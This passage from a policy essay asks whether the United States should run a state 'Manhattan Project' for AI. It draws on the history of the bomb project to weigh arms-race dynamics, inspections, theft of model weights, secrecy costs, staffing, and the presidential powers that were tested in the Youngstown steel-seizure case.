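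*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a successful American AI project would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was meant to defend. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer objects to government shareholdings as well as outright ownership, arguing that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserved support.

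The history partly supports the critics. In 1944 congressional leaders approved money for a bomb project they knew almost nothing about, and officials kept Szilard's petition from the president. Aschenbrenner knows Congress was left out and suggests that the Senate confirm the people who run an AI project. That would help with appointments, but senators would still need staff with security clearances who could tell whether its managers were misleading them.

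Power could also become concentrated if AI is left to private companies, since one might pull far ahead of the others. Regulators could at least see this happening and respond, whereas a government that owned the only project would have to restrain itself.

### Would it start a race?

Rivals would notice a huge American project. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine top researchers working in a "desert compound" that satellites could easily observe, and argue that China would not wait for the United States to finish. It might corrupt the training data, hack the cooling system or even bomb the site. They call this threat "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already discourages any country from trying to dominate.

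That kind of deterrence depends on knowing what the other side is doing. Georgy Flerov could tell in 1942 that the Americans had a secret programme, but he could not reliably judge its size from the journals. A country that misjudged a rival's progress might attack a harmless data centre or ignore a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections to reduce this risk.

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. If superintelligence is powerful enough to overwhelm other countries' armed forces, rivals have a reason to attack the project building it, losing control of the system would be disastrous, and whoever controls it could also dominate their own country. They therefore think each country would prefer that neither raced, and would race only if it expected the other to.

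Suppose, for illustration, that a country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, both racing at 2, and holding back while the other races at 1. If *p* is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 1 + 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2 + *p*. Holding back is then better whenever *p* is above one half, so inspections that build trust can prevent a race. But if an official values racing alone at 5, because she is confident of controlling the result, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is always higher than 1 + 3*p*. Much of the disagreement about a Manhattan Project for AI is about whether the value of racing alone is closer to 3 or to 5.

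The precedents suggest that both restraint and inspections matter. Truman announced work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and within a month Stalin had ordered one too. An announced American AI project could easily have the same effect on China. This is a particular concern because Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. Inspections matter because the Soviet Union built a huge biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an AI moratorium without verification to fail in the same way.

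Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That seems optimistic, since the companies most likely to build superintelligence also train commercial models in the same data centres. Still, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest alone could push countries towards a moratorium. Ya Libnan reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

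Allies might also react by building their own models. The June export order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models as a side effect of American worries about cybersecurity. In response, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) sets out a plan for the European Union, Canada and Australia to build their own frontier AI, though Leicht says readers may instead take it as proof that the idea is hopeless. Britain had a similar reason to build its own bomb after the Americans stopped sharing nuclear information in 1946. Building a leading AI model would be harder for these countries than building the bomb was for Britain, because the leading models would keep improving while they tried to catch up.

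### Testing the bomb comparison

The table compares the conditions behind the main historical findings with those of AI in late 2026.

| | The bomb | Leading AI models | Historical finding | For AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $33 billion in total, in today's prices | About $725 billion of investment by four companies planned for 2026 | Early state money saves time | Weaker |
| Scarce input | Uranium | Advanced chips | Withholding it delays rivals | Probably stronger |
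| What a spy can steal | A design | A finished model | Theft saves a rival time | Stronger |
| Gap to the next group | Four years | A few months | Secrecy buys a year or two | Weaker, though months may matter more |
| Public use | None during the war | Hundreds of millions of users | Secrecy costs outsiders inventions | Stronger |
| Staff | 130,000 at the peak | Perhaps a few hundred researchers in one project | Recruiting experts disrupts outside science | Unclear |

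Stine put the Manhattan Project's cost at $22 billion in 2008 prices, and prices have since risen by about half. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, more than twenty times the project's inflation-adjusted cost. That is about 2.4 per cent of a $30 trillion economy, or six times the bomb project's share in its peak year. Some of the money pays for ordinary cloud computing, but companies are already building huge plants before anyone knows whether they will pay off, which Groves needed a government to do. They also pursue several approaches at once, because they compete. A state project could pool their chips for one very large training run, but this would not increase the total supply.

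Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium, and in some ways chips are easier to withhold. Uranium turned out to be common once the Soviet Union looked for it, whereas China is still trying to copy the machines that make the best chips. Chips also go out of date, so a country that stockpiles them soon needs more. But chips are sold worldwide, and foreign developers can rent them over the internet. The United States also depends on foreign suppliers. Harris and Harris note that most advanced chips come from Taiwan and that American data centres rely on Chinese parts.

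Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow the design of the bomb, but the Soviets still needed four years to produce the plutonium. A model's weights, by contrast, contain the results of all the computing used to train it. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train. This risk of theft is the best argument for state-level security. However, a stolen model goes out of date within months, so a rival that relied on theft would have to keep stealing.

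Schneier and Sanders write that open and Chinese models trail the leading companies by "only a few months". They were arguing that the companies are poor investments, so they had reason to stress how small the gap is. The gap has stayed small even though American companies already hide most of their methods. If stricter secrecy lengthened a four-month gap by half, the companies would gain two months.

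Two months might matter more than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI systems that make research ten times as fast, in which case two months would bring as much progress as twenty months do now. We also do not know how rivals keep up. If they make the same discoveries themselves, secrecy will not slow them much. If they train their models on the answers American models give to customers, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing, withdrawing those American models from sale would slow them more than withholding papers would.

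**Public use.** Withdrawing the models would hurt their customers, who are the people most likely to invent something with them. The patent studies found that secrecy reduced follow-on inventions mainly among outsiders, and AI has far more outsiders than wartime radar did. Withdrawing the models would also hurt the economy. Futurism cites an analysis by the St. Louis Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, which attributes around 38 per cent of American growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI-related spending, though some economists disagree.

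The state could not hide a takeover of a leading AI company, because so many people use its models. If the company stopped releasing products and its researchers left for a secure site, customers and rivals would notice within days. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid its existence from most of Congress, but the leaders of an AI project could probably hide only its methods and results.

Gibbons also points out that nuclear weapons do harm when a government launches them, whereas an AI model could do harm after its release, when millions of people have access to it. A government that controlled research but still sold the results would have to deal with misuse much as companies do now.

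**Staff.** AI increasingly does part of the research itself. People at the leading companies told Harris and Harris that AI had written as much as half of their code by February 2025, and that they expected 75 per cent by the end of the year. Anthropic later reported, from its own figures, that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, though writing code is only part of research. Hendrycks and colleagues describe 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. That is equivalent to a million researchers, but their example assumes that progress speeds up only tenfold. Much of the work would presumably still have to wait for experiments to run on scarce chips.

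A state-run AI programme might take fewer people away from universities than the Manhattan Project did. But AI talent is concentrated in a few companies, and losing even a few hundred of the best people could hurt everyone else. Researchers outside the programme might also have no access to the AI doing most of the research. We cannot tell from the precedents which effect would be larger.

Excluding foreigners would probably do more harm now than in 1940, because so many of the best AI researchers at American institutions come from China. Harris and Harris consider some of them a serious spying risk. The Manhattan Project faced a milder version of this problem and usually accepted the risk, because it could not do without its refugee scientists. If AI takes over more of the research, managers will find it easier to turn people away.

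If a project replaced most of its staff with AI, fewer people would be in a position to object. Aschenbrenner notes in a footnote that a company head who wanted to seize power would not need his employees' help if AI had replaced them. The same applies to a government official. Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project did not stop the bomb, but physicists were able to insist that Los Alamos remain civilian because the Army needed them.

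It is unclear whether compartmentalisation would slow an AI project as much as it slowed the wartime scientists. AI research is more like the work at Los Alamos than like building a pipeline at Oak Ridge, so rules against discussion would probably hinder progress. However, an AI system that could read every team's results might notice connections that separated researchers had missed, as Oppenheimer did with thermal diffusion. That system would also be a valuable target for spies.

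### What could the president do without Congress?

The main precedent on seizing companies is from 1952, during the Korean War, when President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills just before a strike. Truman said the troops needed the steel. The companies' presidents were to keep running the mills for the government, so daily work there would have changed little.

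In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to seize steel mills, because no law authorised it and the Constitution did not allow him to make one. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants during labour disputes. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion, which courts still use, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when Congress has opposed it.

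A president who seized OpenAI's data centres on his own authority would therefore probably lose in court. But judges may defer more to national security claims than they did in 1952, as the appeals court did in Anthropic's case. A president can also often find an existing law that gets him much of what he wants.

- **The Defense Production Act**, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the government direct scarce materials, which might include chips. It can protect companies from competition law if they cooperate at the government's request. The original law of 1950 allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.
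- **Export controls** were "the sharpest sword" the administration had at short notice in June, according to Leicht. They can take a product off the market, but they do not let officials direct research.
- **Contracts and shares** depend on the company's agreement, though the government can apply pressure. In August 2025 it took about a tenth of the chip maker Intel, largely in exchange for grants it already owed the company.
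- **Secrecy laws** fit AI poorly. Invention secrecy orders apply only to patent applications, and Restricted Data covers nuclear information. Congress could create a similar category for AI, but the courts never decided whether the existing one can silence a private citizen.

Congress could authorise a full takeover, but the Constitution requires fair compensation for private property. Schneier and Sanders mention talk of trillion-dollar valuations when OpenAI and Anthropic filed to go public. At that price, buying both would cost about $2 trillion, some sixty times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Buying them after a crash would be much cheaper, but a government that feared losing a race would be unlikely to wait.

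According to Futurism, Sam Altman has said that it might be better if AGI were a government project, but that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". Even a lawful takeover would give the government only a company's buildings, chips and weights, not its researchers. Schneier and Sanders propose paying the researchers like civil servants and accept that some would leave. Aschenbrenner's secure site would also need researchers willing to live under surveillance, and they could find well-paid work elsewhere unless the government had taken over every other AI company too.
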